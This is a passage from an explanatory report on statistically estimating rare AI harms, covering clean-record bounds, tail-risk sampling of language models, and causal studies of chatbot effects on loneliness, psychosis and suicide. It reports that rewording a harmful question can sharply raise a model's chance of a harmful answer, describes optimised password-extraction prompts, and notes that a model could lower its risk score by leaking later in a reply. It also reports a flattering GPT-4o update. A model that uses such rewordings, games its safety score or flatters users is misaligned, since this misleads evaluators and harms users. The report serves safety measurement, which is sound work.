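A million conversations can contain much less information than a million independent trials. Suppose that the 1.3 million conversations came from 130,000 people who held ten each, and that the failure occurs in every conversation with someone who has a particular delusion and in no others. Ten conversations with the same person then provide no more information than one, so the *effective sample size* is 130,000 and the bound rises from 2.3 to 23 per million.

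Usually the conversations of one person are similar but not identical in this respect. A standard formula for such cases is

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of conversations per person and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more than those of strangers) to 1 (identical). With ρ = 0.5, the 1.3 million conversations count as about 236,000, and the bound is roughly 13 per million.

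Failures can also come in series. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe this with two unknown probabilities, that a run of the software fails and that the next run fails after a failure. If the second is 90%, a series contains ten failures on average. A clean record then puts an upper bound on how often a series begins, so the bound on the rate of individual failures is ten times the one given by the rule of three.

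The most serious shared cause is the model itself, because a developer can change it for everybody at once, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with a GPT-4o update that made the model too flattering. Suppose a developer updates its chatbot 50 times in a year without a disaster. If a disaster would come from a bad update, we have only 50 trials, and the upper bound on the risk is about 6% per update, even if users had billions of conversations that year. Counting conversations is also misleading if a disaster would come from a new trick for getting around the chatbot's safeguards, because it may take years for someone to find one, and then thousands of people can copy it within a day.

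### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers faced the same problem long before chatbots. A common requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain why this requirement is less strict than it sounds. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met it would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years.

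Two NASA researchers calculated how long it would take to test software to a similar standard. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered a system that may fail once in a billion ten-hour flights, or once in 10 billion hours. This is how long testers would wait, on average, for a single failure:

| Copies running at once | Time until the first failure |
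|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A clean test would need to last three times as long to establish that rate with 95% confidence.

Unlike aircraft makers, chatbot developers have more than enough hours of operation. If 1.2 billion people each used a chatbot for an hour a week, they would reach 10 billion hours in about eight weeks. But the calculation assumes that the testers see every failure, and Butler and Finelli point out that somebody has to determine whether each answer is correct. Nobody does that for 12 billion conversations a week, because developers have too few people checking.

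Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini analysed the testing of a military-style command and control system whose engineers repaired a fault after each failure. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times as long as the system could then run, on average, before failing again. After 130 failures, it was 70 times as long. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. ChatGPT has a billion users, and if each used it for an hour a week, together they would run into a fault of that kind about 27 times a week.

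Combining safeguards may not spare a developer long tests, because the developer would still have to show that the safeguards fail independently. If the model answers one dangerous request in 1,000 and a separate filter misses one in 1,000, independent failures should coincide only once in a million requests. If the same odd wording fools both, they could fail together once in 1,000. Butler and Finelli studied the same idea in aircraft software, where several teams each write their own version of a program and the computer takes a majority vote. They found that testing for independence takes as long as testing the whole system, because it means showing that two versions almost never fail together.

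For cars, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research organisation, published the best-known calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, the cars would have to drive

3 ÷ 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years. If one person died along the way, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles. By the estimates of Mengesha and colleagues, all driverless cars in the United States drove about 244 million miles in 2024 and 2025 together, so even a spotless record over both years would have fallen slightly short.

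### What prior evidence adds

The rule of three uses only the sample. But engineers usually know something about a system before it enters service, from its design, tests or similar systems. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge by starting with a *prior*, a probability for each possible failure rate, and updating it with the data.

What we conclude from a clean record depends heavily on the prior, which is what we assumed about the failure rate before seeing the record. Suppose we start by treating every failure rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely. After n clean conversations, the probability that the next n will also be clean is (n + 1) ÷ (2n + 1), or about 50%. Someone who started with more trust in the system would get a much higher figure from the same record. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that, when there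 are few or no failures, using convenient assumptions to fill in a complete prior can lead to dangerously unsound conclusions.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids this because it requires experts to state only what they can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that the rate is at most one in 10 million." Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim the developer wants to make.

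Say the claim is that the rate is at most one in a million. The least favourable prior puts the expert's 90% on a rate of exactly one in 10 million, the worst rate that still fits the statement. It puts the other 10% just above one in a million, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as it can be. After n clean conversations,

confidence = 0.9 × A ÷ (0.9 × A + 0.1 × B)

where A is the probability of a clean record at one in 10 million and B is its probability at one in a million. For 1.3 million conversations, A is 88% and B is 27%, so the confidence is about 97%. Without the expert, the clean sample would support the claim with only 73% confidence.

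The amount of evidence needed to reach 95% confidence depends on how sure the expert was:

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10 million | Clean conversations needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 million |
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 90% | 830,000 |
| None stated (rule of three) | 3 million |

An expert who is only 50% sure doesn't help the developer at all, because the method assumes the worst about the other 50%. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that the method could reduce the test miles required for driverless cars to a feasible number if confidence is already fairly high. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to records that contain some failures, since AI systems do fail in operation.

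Developers can also combine this kind of inference with a gradual release. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme that limits a vehicle's use at first and relaxes the limits as safe operation accumulates. This helps because, by the rule of three, a system with n clean conversations could still cause three disasters on average in the next n, but only 0.3 in the next n ÷ 10. The first disaster, if it happens, would then come while few people are using the system.

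For AI disasters, the weak point is the expert's 90%. Aircraft engineers can base such a figure on a specification and decades of similar systems, but nobody has a comparable basis for estimating how likely a new language model is to help someone start an epidemic. If the expert is confident because of the clean record so far, the calculation counts that record twice.

### Average harm and the missing disaster

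We can't estimate expected harm from the rate of harmful conversations alone, because one disaster can outweigh a vast number of small harms. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 causes $100 of damage, for example through a bad purchase, and one in a trillion causes a disaster costing $1 trillion. The small harms average one cent per conversation and the disaster averages one dollar, so the disaster accounts for 99% of the expected damage.

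With 12 billion conversations a week, such a disaster would happen about once every 19 months, and more than half of years would pass without one. An analyst who averaged the damage in a clean year would report one cent per conversation, about a hundredth of the true average. Better records of bad purchases would not fix this error. In a year with one disaster, the same analyst would report about $1.61 per conversation, which is too high.

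These numbers are invented, and someone who thinks a disaster is a thousand times less likely would attribute only about 9% of the expected damage to it. A clean record can't show which estimate is right, so researchers have looked for evidence in events that did happen or that they can cause on purpose.

### Near misses as warnings

Near misses are more common than disasters, so they seem to offer a way around the shortage of data. But counting them doesn't lower the bound by itself. Suppose that an AI agent tries to send customers' money to the wrong account 100 times, and the bank's own check stops it every time. By the rule of three, the check could fail in up to 3% of such cases, and

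100 × 3% = 3

Three expected losses is exactly the bound we would have had if nobody had recorded the near misses.

Near misses are more useful when there is separate evidence of how often the last barrier fails. If the bank sends 3,000 fake wrong transfers through its check and the check stops them all, the bank can be about 95% confident that the check misses at most 0.1% of such transfers. The 100 near misses then correspond to at most 0.1 expected losses. This only works if the fake transfers resemble the agent's real mistakes. Many disasters can't be tested this way. For example, measuring how often terrorists succeed with a chatbot's instructions would require letting them try.

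Even without a number, near misses show which barriers are under strain, and the bank would be wise to fix its agent before the check fails. A lack of near misses is less informative, because some disasters have no earlier stage that anyone recognises. For example, an agent that finds a new way to move money may never trigger the bank's check.

### Oversampling the risky cases

If disasters are rare in a random sample, researchers can sample more heavily where they expect them and then correct for having done so. Williams and colleagues suggest this as an extension of their method. Suppose that 1% of conversations concern dangerous chemicals, that one in 100,000 of those goes badly wrong, and that nothing goes wrong elsewhere. The overall rate is one in 10 million. A random million conversations would include 10,000 about chemicals and yield 0.1 failures on average. A million conversations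 that are all about chemicals would yield ten, and the developer can recover the overall rate:

10 ÷ 1,000,000 × 1% = 1 in 10 million

This approach relies on the assumption that nothing goes wrong in other conversations. If failures occur in conversations that nobody considered risky, such as a question about a fish tank, the developer has sampled almost entirely from the wrong conversations. The rule of three still applies to a clean result from the few ordinary conversations it checked.

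The same idea applies to repeated answers to a single question. Language models generate text partly at random, so a model can refuse a question a thousand times and give a harmful answer the next time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked five small models 313 harmful questions. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions when it answered each one once. After 10,000 tries per question, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

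To avoid so many tries, the researchers made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activity towards harmful answers. They sampled from this version and gave each answer a weight:

weight = probability of the answer in the real model ÷ its probability in the unsafe version

If an answer has a probability of one in a million in the real model and one in 100 in the unsafe version, its weight is the ratio of the two, one in 10,000. Five such answers in 500 samples give an estimate of 5 ÷ 500 ÷ 10,000, or one in a million. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. It generally matched the results of plain repetition while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

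The agreement is good evidence that the method's estimates are accurate for probabilities down to roughly one in 10,000. Below that, 10,000 plain samples are too few for a comparison, so the method's smaller estimates are largely unchecked. Angell and colleagues also needed the models' weights, which outsiders don't have for ChatGPT or Claude, and relied on another model to judge which answers were harmful.

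Their most worrying result is that rewording a question can greatly raise the chance of a harmful answer. They asked Microsoft's Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes and estimated the chance of a harmful answer at about one in a million. When they asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread", the estimate was 19%. The second question was the worst of 25 harmless-looking rewrites, so most rewordings matter less. But a developer who tests only one version of each question could underestimate the risk by a factor of about 200,000.

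*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare events in stages, without needing the model's weights. If one prompt in ten leads to a very long answer, and one in ten of those leads to an extremely long one, the probability of an extremely long answer is one in 100. Further stages can reach much rarer events. At each stage, the method looks for new prompts near those that produced the worst results so far. With as few as 200 trials, it estimated how often models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ramble.

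But the prompts are strings of words picked at random from another model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues warn that the probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. Developers can use the probabilities to compare two models fairly under the same artificial conditions, but they still need real conversations to learn what will happen to real users.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during a test. This applies especially to agents, because they can act on other computers, whereas a harmful text can stay in the laboratory.

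### Extrapolating from the worst cases

It may be possible to forecast disasters without causing any. A question can come close to producing a harmful answer even if it never does so in a test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, estimate each question's probability of a harmful answer and look at how the highest probabilities grow as they add questions.

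Suppose that, in a test with 1,000 questions, the tenth riskiest has a 0.01% chance of a harmful answer and the riskiest has a 1% chance. As powers of ten, these are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻², so the exponent halves between the one-in-100 question and the one-in-1,000 question. If it halves again with every further factor of ten, the riskiest of 10,000 questions will have a 10% chance (10⁻¹) of a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 100,000 will have a 32% chance (10⁻⁰·⁵).

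Jones and colleagues turn each probability p into a score and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores:

score = −ln(−ln p)

ln(share of questions with at least this score) = a × score + b

Researchers then extend the line to the number of questions they expect in real use. The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood.

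In the main test, another model wrote questions that tried to extract instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When the researchers used 900 questions to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Over a wider range of settings, including smaller tests, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. The average error in those settings was about a factor of 50, so some errors must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

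These results are encouraging for forecasts of something that hadn't happened in the test. But in most of them, "harmful answer" meant one specific sentence, because calculating its probability takes little compute. The forecasts also covered at most a thousand times as many questions as the test, while a year of ChatGPT use, at ten conversations per user per week, is almost half a million times OpenAI's 1.3 million conversations. And the later questions came from the same source as the test questions, whereas real attackers change their questions when the first ones fail.

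Later tests gave mixed results. Angell and colleagues used part of their reworded questions to predict the worst risk among the rest, and the predictions were close. But the second group was only a little over twice as large as the first and contained rewordings of the same original questions. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the straight-line forecast on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, the public collection of chats, and measured the probability that a model begins its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst case was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for a group only eight times as large.

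Schwarzer and Niekum describe two ways a forecast can underestimate risk. The highest scores may follow a curve rather than a line, so that the risk grows faster than the forecast, or the test may lack a rare kind of question altogether. In their experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks. A group of 891 prompts usually contained at least one attack, but a test with 44 usually contained none, so a line fitted to the test scores could not predict the effect of an attack.

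Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model instead of the forecast, by training it until its worst cases lie close to the line. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about three. A model trained this way could learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in the reply, after the part that the score covers. They checked more than 8,000 longer replies from a trained model and found no leaks. Their largest trained model had 8 billion parameters, and they leave tests on the much larger models behind leading chatbots to future work.

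## Did the AI cause the harm, and compared with what?

The rates so far count what happened during or after the use of an AI system. They don't show how much of it would have happened anyway. A news report that a chatbot drove a man to suicide makes three claims at once:

1. The system misbehaved.
2. The user came to harm.
3. The harm would not have happened without the system.

The pharmacy case shows how easily rule-breaking and harm can occur separately. The assistant broke its rule 400 times, and 397 of those children stayed well. The child whose father entered pounds fell ill even though the assistant had followed its rule. Without the assistant, that father might have made a mistake reading the leaflet too.

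A transcript can often settle the first claim, and a medical record can often settle the second. The third depends on how the same person's life would have gone without the chatbot, which researchers call the *counterfactual*. Nobody can observe this, so researchers have to estimate it from other people, or from the same people at other times.

### A hundred thousand deaths without any effect

An estimated 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, the latest year covered by WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use*, a page of the World Health Organization. The rate was 8.9 per 100,000 people after adjustment for age, according to IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025), a statement from an international association for suicide prevention. If we round that to 9 and apply it to ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, we get

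1,200,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 108,000 deaths a year

That is more than 2,000 a week, on the assumption that AI has no effect at all.

The calculation treats the users as the same 1.2 billion people all year, with the world's mix of ages and countries, but their real mix is different. UN News (2025) gives regional suicide rates from 4.0 per 100,000 in the Eastern Mediterranean to 11.5 in Africa. Applied to 1.2 billion people, those rates would mean between 48,000 and 138,000 deaths. Small children rarely die by suicide and rarely use ChatGPT, so the true rate for users could well be higher than the world average. The published rates are also uncertain, because WHO has good death records for only 86 of 183 countries and relies on modelling for the rest, where about 61% of suicides occur.

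Suppose that one in ten of the 108,000 had told the chatbot about their despair. Their families could find 10,800 distressing transcripts a year, even if the chatbot had made no difference to any of these deaths. (OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning, which suggests that such transcripts are common.) So even a long collection of cases can't show whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides.

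The total can't show it either, unless the effect is large. If chatbots raised the number by 1%, about 1,080 more people would die each year. Chance alone moves a total of 108,000 by only about 640 either way, so the increase would stand out if we knew exactly how many deaths to expect. But a drop in the rate from 9 to 8.9 lowers the expected number by 1,200, and the world's rate fell by that much between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An effect of a thousand deaths a year, whether caused or prevented by chatbots, would therefore be hard to detect in the world's statistics.

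### What randomised trials have compared

A randomised trial assigns treatments by chance, so the groups should differ only in the treatment and its effects. What the trial can show depends on what the comparison group does.

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two styles of voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot emotionally, even after the researchers adjusted for where each person started.

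This is the trial's best-known result, but it isn't a randomised one, because participants decided for themselves how long to chat. People whose lives were getting lonelier may have chatted more for that reason. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but everybody had a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues can't tell whether ChatGPT or the season was responsible. The comparison of voice with text was randomised, but the researchers adjusted it for time spent chatting. The voice versions led people to chat longer, and adjusting for a consequence of the treatment can undo the benefit of random assignment.

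Later trials varied the chatbot's personality. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, gave 2,028 British adults versions of Meta's Llama model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and personal. After four weeks of conversations every weekday, the warmer versions made people about six points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended. These versions had no measurable effect on emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05).

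Some participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as a sign of growing dependency. They express the effect of warmth on this pattern as a *number needed to harm*, the number of people who must be exposed for one more to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ difference in risk = 23

The warm versions raised the share of people with this pattern by about 4.3 percentage points. The pattern is not a diagnosis, and the evidence for the difference is moderate (a one-sided p-value of 0.025). Because the comparison is between two kinds of chatbot, it can help a developer choose a personality but can't help a user decide whether to use a chatbot at all.

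The same is true of the main result in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). The study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some discussed personal matters with a chatbot that affirmed their views, some with a neutral chatbot and some with one that challenged them, while the rest had no AI conversations. People who used the affirming chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. The affirming chatbot's users spent no less time with other people.

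By August 2026, few researchers had compared using a chatbot with not using one, according to *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026). One earlier trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), had people either talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for three weeks, and found no significant difference in loneliness or social health between the two groups.

The clearest test is *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026), a trial of 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Software blocked more than thirty AI assistants for one day in the control group and for 14 days in the other group. Loneliness in the 14-day group fell by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the control group, roughly a move from the 50th percentile to the 46th. The 14-day group also reported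 seeing more people in person. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, although only 442 of the 625 participants answered that survey.

Most of these people used ChatGPT mainly for productivity rather than company. Some told the researchers that they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to an AI. Using an AI could plausibly cause a small harm by replacing such conversations. No search of transcripts would find this harm, because every answer might have been excellent.

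Still, the participants knew which group they were in, reported their own loneliness and had all been willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on emotional state or broader well-being. This is reasonable evidence that ordinary use makes some regular users slightly lonelier, but it doesn't show that use causes illness.

Trials last weeks, while some harms may take years to appear. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) twice surveyed users of Character.AI, a service with chatbots that play characters, about a year apart, and linked sustained companionship to lower well-being. But only 439 of the 1,182 people answered the second survey. The researchers corrected statistically for the missing people, which works only if their model of who drops out is right. Nobody had assigned people to chatbots at random either, so losing a friend during the year, for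 example, could have both lowered someone's well-being and led them to stay with a chatbot.

None of these studies could detect an effect on suicide. At a rate of 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, we would expect 0.002 deaths among 625 people in two weeks. A one-year trial would need about 260,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate, and about 18 million in each to have the same chance of detecting a 10% increase. Only the largest developers have that many users. They couldn't ethically assign people to a version they believed to be dangerous, but they could randomly choose who gets a new safeguard first. Nobody would then have a worse product than before, although the developer would still need to find out who had died.

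### Psychiatric records

Hospitals see the severe cases that small trials miss. Danish researchers searched 10.7 million notes on 53,974 patients of a regional psychiatric service, from September 2022 to June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings. Two of them then read every match:

| Patients | Number |
|---|---|
| In the records | 53,974 |
| With a note that contained one of the search terms | 126 |
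| With possible harm from a chatbot | 38 |
| …of whom delusions | 11 |
| …of whom suicidality or self-harm | 6 |
| …of whom eating disorders | 5 |
| With apparently constructive use for their mental health | 32 |

The 38 are 0.07% of the patients, but this isn't a harm rate, because staff didn't routinely ask about chatbots and it is hard to believe that only one patient in 430 used one. Comparing the 38 with the 32 also doesn't show that harm is slightly more common than help. A psychiatrist has much more reason to record that a patient believes ChatGPT is sending him secret messages than that it helped another patient understand her diagnosis.

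The notes also can't establish whether the symptoms or the chatbot use came first. A man who is becoming manic may write to a chatbot all night because he can't sleep, and the chatbot may then encourage his grandiose ideas. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, the doctors judged the chatbot to be one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) gathered 185 reports in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*. Such a series can show how delusions develop, but measuring how much chatbots add to the risk would require a comparison group of people without delusions. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review for psychiatrists, concludes that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and that the reports can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen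 psychosis.

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the Danish researchers, nevertheless considers chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder and urges caution, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. A doctor can reasonably advise a vulnerable patient to be careful on much weaker evidence than is needed to conclude that chatbots have increased the number of psychoses in Denmark.

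A *case-control study* would get closer to that second question. Researchers would ask every new patient with psychosis about chatbot use before the first symptoms, and put the same question to healthy people of the same age from the same area. If 30 of 100 patients and 20 of 100 healthy people had chatted every night, the odds of heavy use would be 1.7 times as high among the patients:

(30 ÷ 70) ÷ (20 ÷ 80) = 1.7

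Insomnia and loneliness could still explain such a difference, because they may lead to both late-night chats and psychosis. The researchers would have to measure them as well.

### A few days in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more flattering, then withdrew it within days. This changed the chatbot for a vast number of people at a time unrelated to their state of mind. If the update harmed people, signs of harm should have risen when it was released and fallen after it was withdrawn.

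A simple before-and-after comparison is still risky, because an exam period, a frightening news story or mere familiarity with the chatbot may change people at the same time. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day trial at Google DeepMind in which 992 people used chatbots with or without personal information about them. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on which version they had. Anyone who had followed only the personalised group would have credited personalisation with changes that also occurred in the others.

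The usual remedy is to subtract the change in a group that did not get the update, such as users of a rival chatbot. Suppose that signs of mania rose from 50 to 56 per 100,000 users on ChatGPT, and from 50 to 52 on the rival:

effect = (56 − 50) − (52 − 50) = 4 per 100,000

Statisticians call this *difference in differences*. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the update, which is easier to believe if they had changed by similar amounts for months beforehand.

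OpenAI's logs would allow such a study for signs of distress in conversations. An effect on deaths would be harder to detect. If ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time (an assumption between its published figures for December 2024 and October 2025), about 490 of them would normally have died by suicide in four days. Chance moves that number by about 44 either way, so even with a complete list of deaths, the update would have had to raise it by around 9% for the increase to be distinguishable from chance.

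Slow harms are also hard to trace to the days when the new model was in use. A delusion that began then might not have put someone in hospital until June, long after the old model was back. Users' screenshots show that the model misbehaved, but not how many people were worse off a month later.

### A warning test from drug safety

Drug regulators often have thousands of reports of side effects and no idea how many people took each drug. They use *disproportionality tests*, which compare reports with other reports. The same test would work on a large collection of reports about chatbots. Here are some invented numbers:

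| | Reports of delusions | All other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 40 | 960 |
| All other chatbots | 60 | 5,940 |

The *reporting odds ratio* compares the odds that a report concerns delusions in the two rows:

(40 × 5,940) ÷ (960 × 60) = 4.1

The 95% interval comes from the four counts:

exp(ln 4.125 ± 1.96 × √(1/40 + 1/960 + 1/60 + 1/5,940)) = 2.7 to 6.2

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but researchers often require more evidence before they call a result a signal. *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025), which searched for drugs linked to a dangerous breakdown of muscle, required the lower end of the interval to be above 1, more than 100 reports of the condition for the drug, and a result that passed a strict correction for the number of drugs tested. With 40 reports, Chatbot A would not meet the requirement for more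 than 100.

The table doesn't include the number of users, so the odds ratio is 4.1 however many people use A. *Detecting adverse high-order drug combinations from individual case safety reports* (2025) explains that report databases can't give the true frequency of a side effect because nobody knows how many patients took the drug. If the others have 600 million users, they have 0.1 reports of delusions per million users. With 100 million users, A has 0.4 per million, four times the others' rate. With a billion users, it has 0.04 per million, less than half the others' rate.

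The ratio can rise even when nothing gets worse. If A's developer fixes a billing fault and the other complaints about A drop from 960 to 480, the ratio doubles to 8.3 with the same 40 reports of delusions. Press coverage of A and delusions could also raise it. And if every chatbot causes delusions equally often, the test won't detect the harm, because it only compares chatbots with one another. So the ratio is a reason to read those 40 reports closely and start a proper study, which is how drug regulators use it.

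### What a court can learn about one death

Statistics can say that a chatbot raised a risk, but not whose death it caused. If exposure multiplies the risk of death by R, and nothing else is known about a particular victim, the probability that the exposure was responsible is

(R − 1) ÷ R

If an AI system raises its users' risk of a harm by 1%, the probability that it caused a particular user's harm is about 1%. That probability reaches 50% only when the risk doubles. Some American courts have used a doubling of risk as the threshold in cases about drugs and chemicals, because a civil plaintiff must show that causation is more likely than not.

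A court usually has much more information about the victim than that formula uses. It can order the release of months of messages with their exact times, and compare them with medical records and what friends remember. The messages might show that a teenager wrote that he wanted to tell his mother, the chatbot advised against it, and he kept silent. Evidence like that can make it probable that the chatbot caused the harm in his case, even if chatbots have no effect on the average user. The court can also find out which version he was using, whether a safeguard detected the danger, and whether staff had warned about the fault, none of which a trial of healthy volunteers would reveal.

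According to Mengesha and colleagues, families have brought several wrongful-death suits over people who confided in chatbots, often in thousands of messages. The suits allege that the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards and contributed to mental health problems. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle suits over teenagers' suicides and mental health, which leaves undecided whether the chatbots caused the harm.

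Even a long series of verdicts against developers wouldn't show the overall effect of their systems, because nobody sues over a death that was prevented. Suppose chatbots caused 5,000 suicides in a year and prevented 5,000 others. Courts could rightly decide up to 5,000 cases for the families, even though chatbots hadn't changed the total number of deaths.

### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

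Driverless cars have the fairest published safety comparison in AI. Waymo researchers compared the crash rates of the company's cars with those of human drivers in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025). The study covers the 56.7 million miles Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel up to the end of January 2025.

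The researchers compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same places, on the same types of road and in the same types of vehicle. A comparison with all American driving would have been misleading, because Waymo's cars drove in a few cities and people drive many of their miles on motorways or in snow. The researchers concentrated on crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag, since people rarely report a scratched bumper but Waymo has to. They also sorted the crashes into 11 types, so that they could see if Waymo did worse in one type despite a large improvement in another.

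Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury-causing crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95% interval 87% to 99%), 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or deaths. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common among Waymo's cars.

Several objections remain:

- Waymo's own staff did the analysis. The crash reports are public, but the mileage comes from the company.
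- The human benchmark is an estimate, because the police never hear of some crashes. This matters less than it might seem. If the benchmark were twice too high, the 96% reduction would still be 92%.
- The average human driver includes drunk people and people in old cars without automatic brakes. A sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat.
- At the national death rate, human drivers would have caused about 0.6 deaths over that distance, far too few for a comparison of deaths alone.
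- The comparison is per mile. If cheap rides replace bus journeys, or the cars drive around empty between passengers, the number of crashes in a city could fall by less than the rate suggests.

The data are also dated, since they end in January 2025. But the study is strong evidence that, on the streets and in the period it covers, Waymo's cars injured fewer people than human drivers would have.

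### The equivalent for advice, code and company

Waymo's comparison works because a passenger who doesn't take a driverless car usually takes one with a human driver. It is much less obvious what a chatbot replaces.

| Use | Fair comparison | What to count | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Similar people with the same question who search the web, call a nurse or do nothing | Illness, delayed treatment, needless visits | Sicker people may be more likely to ask a chatbot |
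| Coding | Changes of similar difficulty to the same software, written without AI | Faults and security holes per change, months later | People write more code with AI, so faults can rise in total while the rate falls |
| Companionship | Similar people who spend the time in some other way | Loneliness, time with others, mental health crises | The alternative is a friend for some and an empty room for others |

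Medical advice from a chatbot should be compared with what users would have done without it. Many people who ask a chatbot at midnight have no doctor to ask, so a good doctor's advice is the wrong comparison for them. In hospitals, a doctor is present anyway, so the comparison is with the care that doctor would give without AI. Santoro points out that even a perfect count of bad outcomes per AI-assisted decision couldn't show that AI caused them, and that showing this would take a controlled comparison with unassisted care.

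The average effect of a companion chatbot may be of little use, because the same chatbot could help a widower who speaks to nobody and harm a student who stops going out. A trial would have to record at the start what other company each person has, and report results separately for people with and without it.

### Counting the harm that didn't happen

Mengesha and colleagues want full analyses to consider *net harm*, the harm related to AI minus the harm it avoids by displacing other causes. Four children fell ill in the pharmacy case. Suppose that, without the assistant, parents would have guessed or misread the leaflet, and six children would have fallen ill. One child would have been ill either way:

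harm caused = 4 − 1 = 3

harm avoided = 6 − 1 = 5

net harm = 3 − 5 = −2

On balance, the assistant prevented two children from falling ill. An incident database could include the four who fell ill but not the five who stayed well because of the assistant, so counting incidents makes any system that mostly prevents harm look worse than it is.

Claims of benefit also need a comparison. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety who used Ash, a chatbot built for mental health. Several of the researchers work at Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. Symptoms fell considerably within ten weeks, but there was no control group. People tend to look for help when they feel worst, and many would have felt better ten weeks later without the chatbot. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), which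 reports gains in well-being from another purpose-built app, is better evidence because it was a randomised trial. Neither result applies to general chatbots that weren't designed for mental health.

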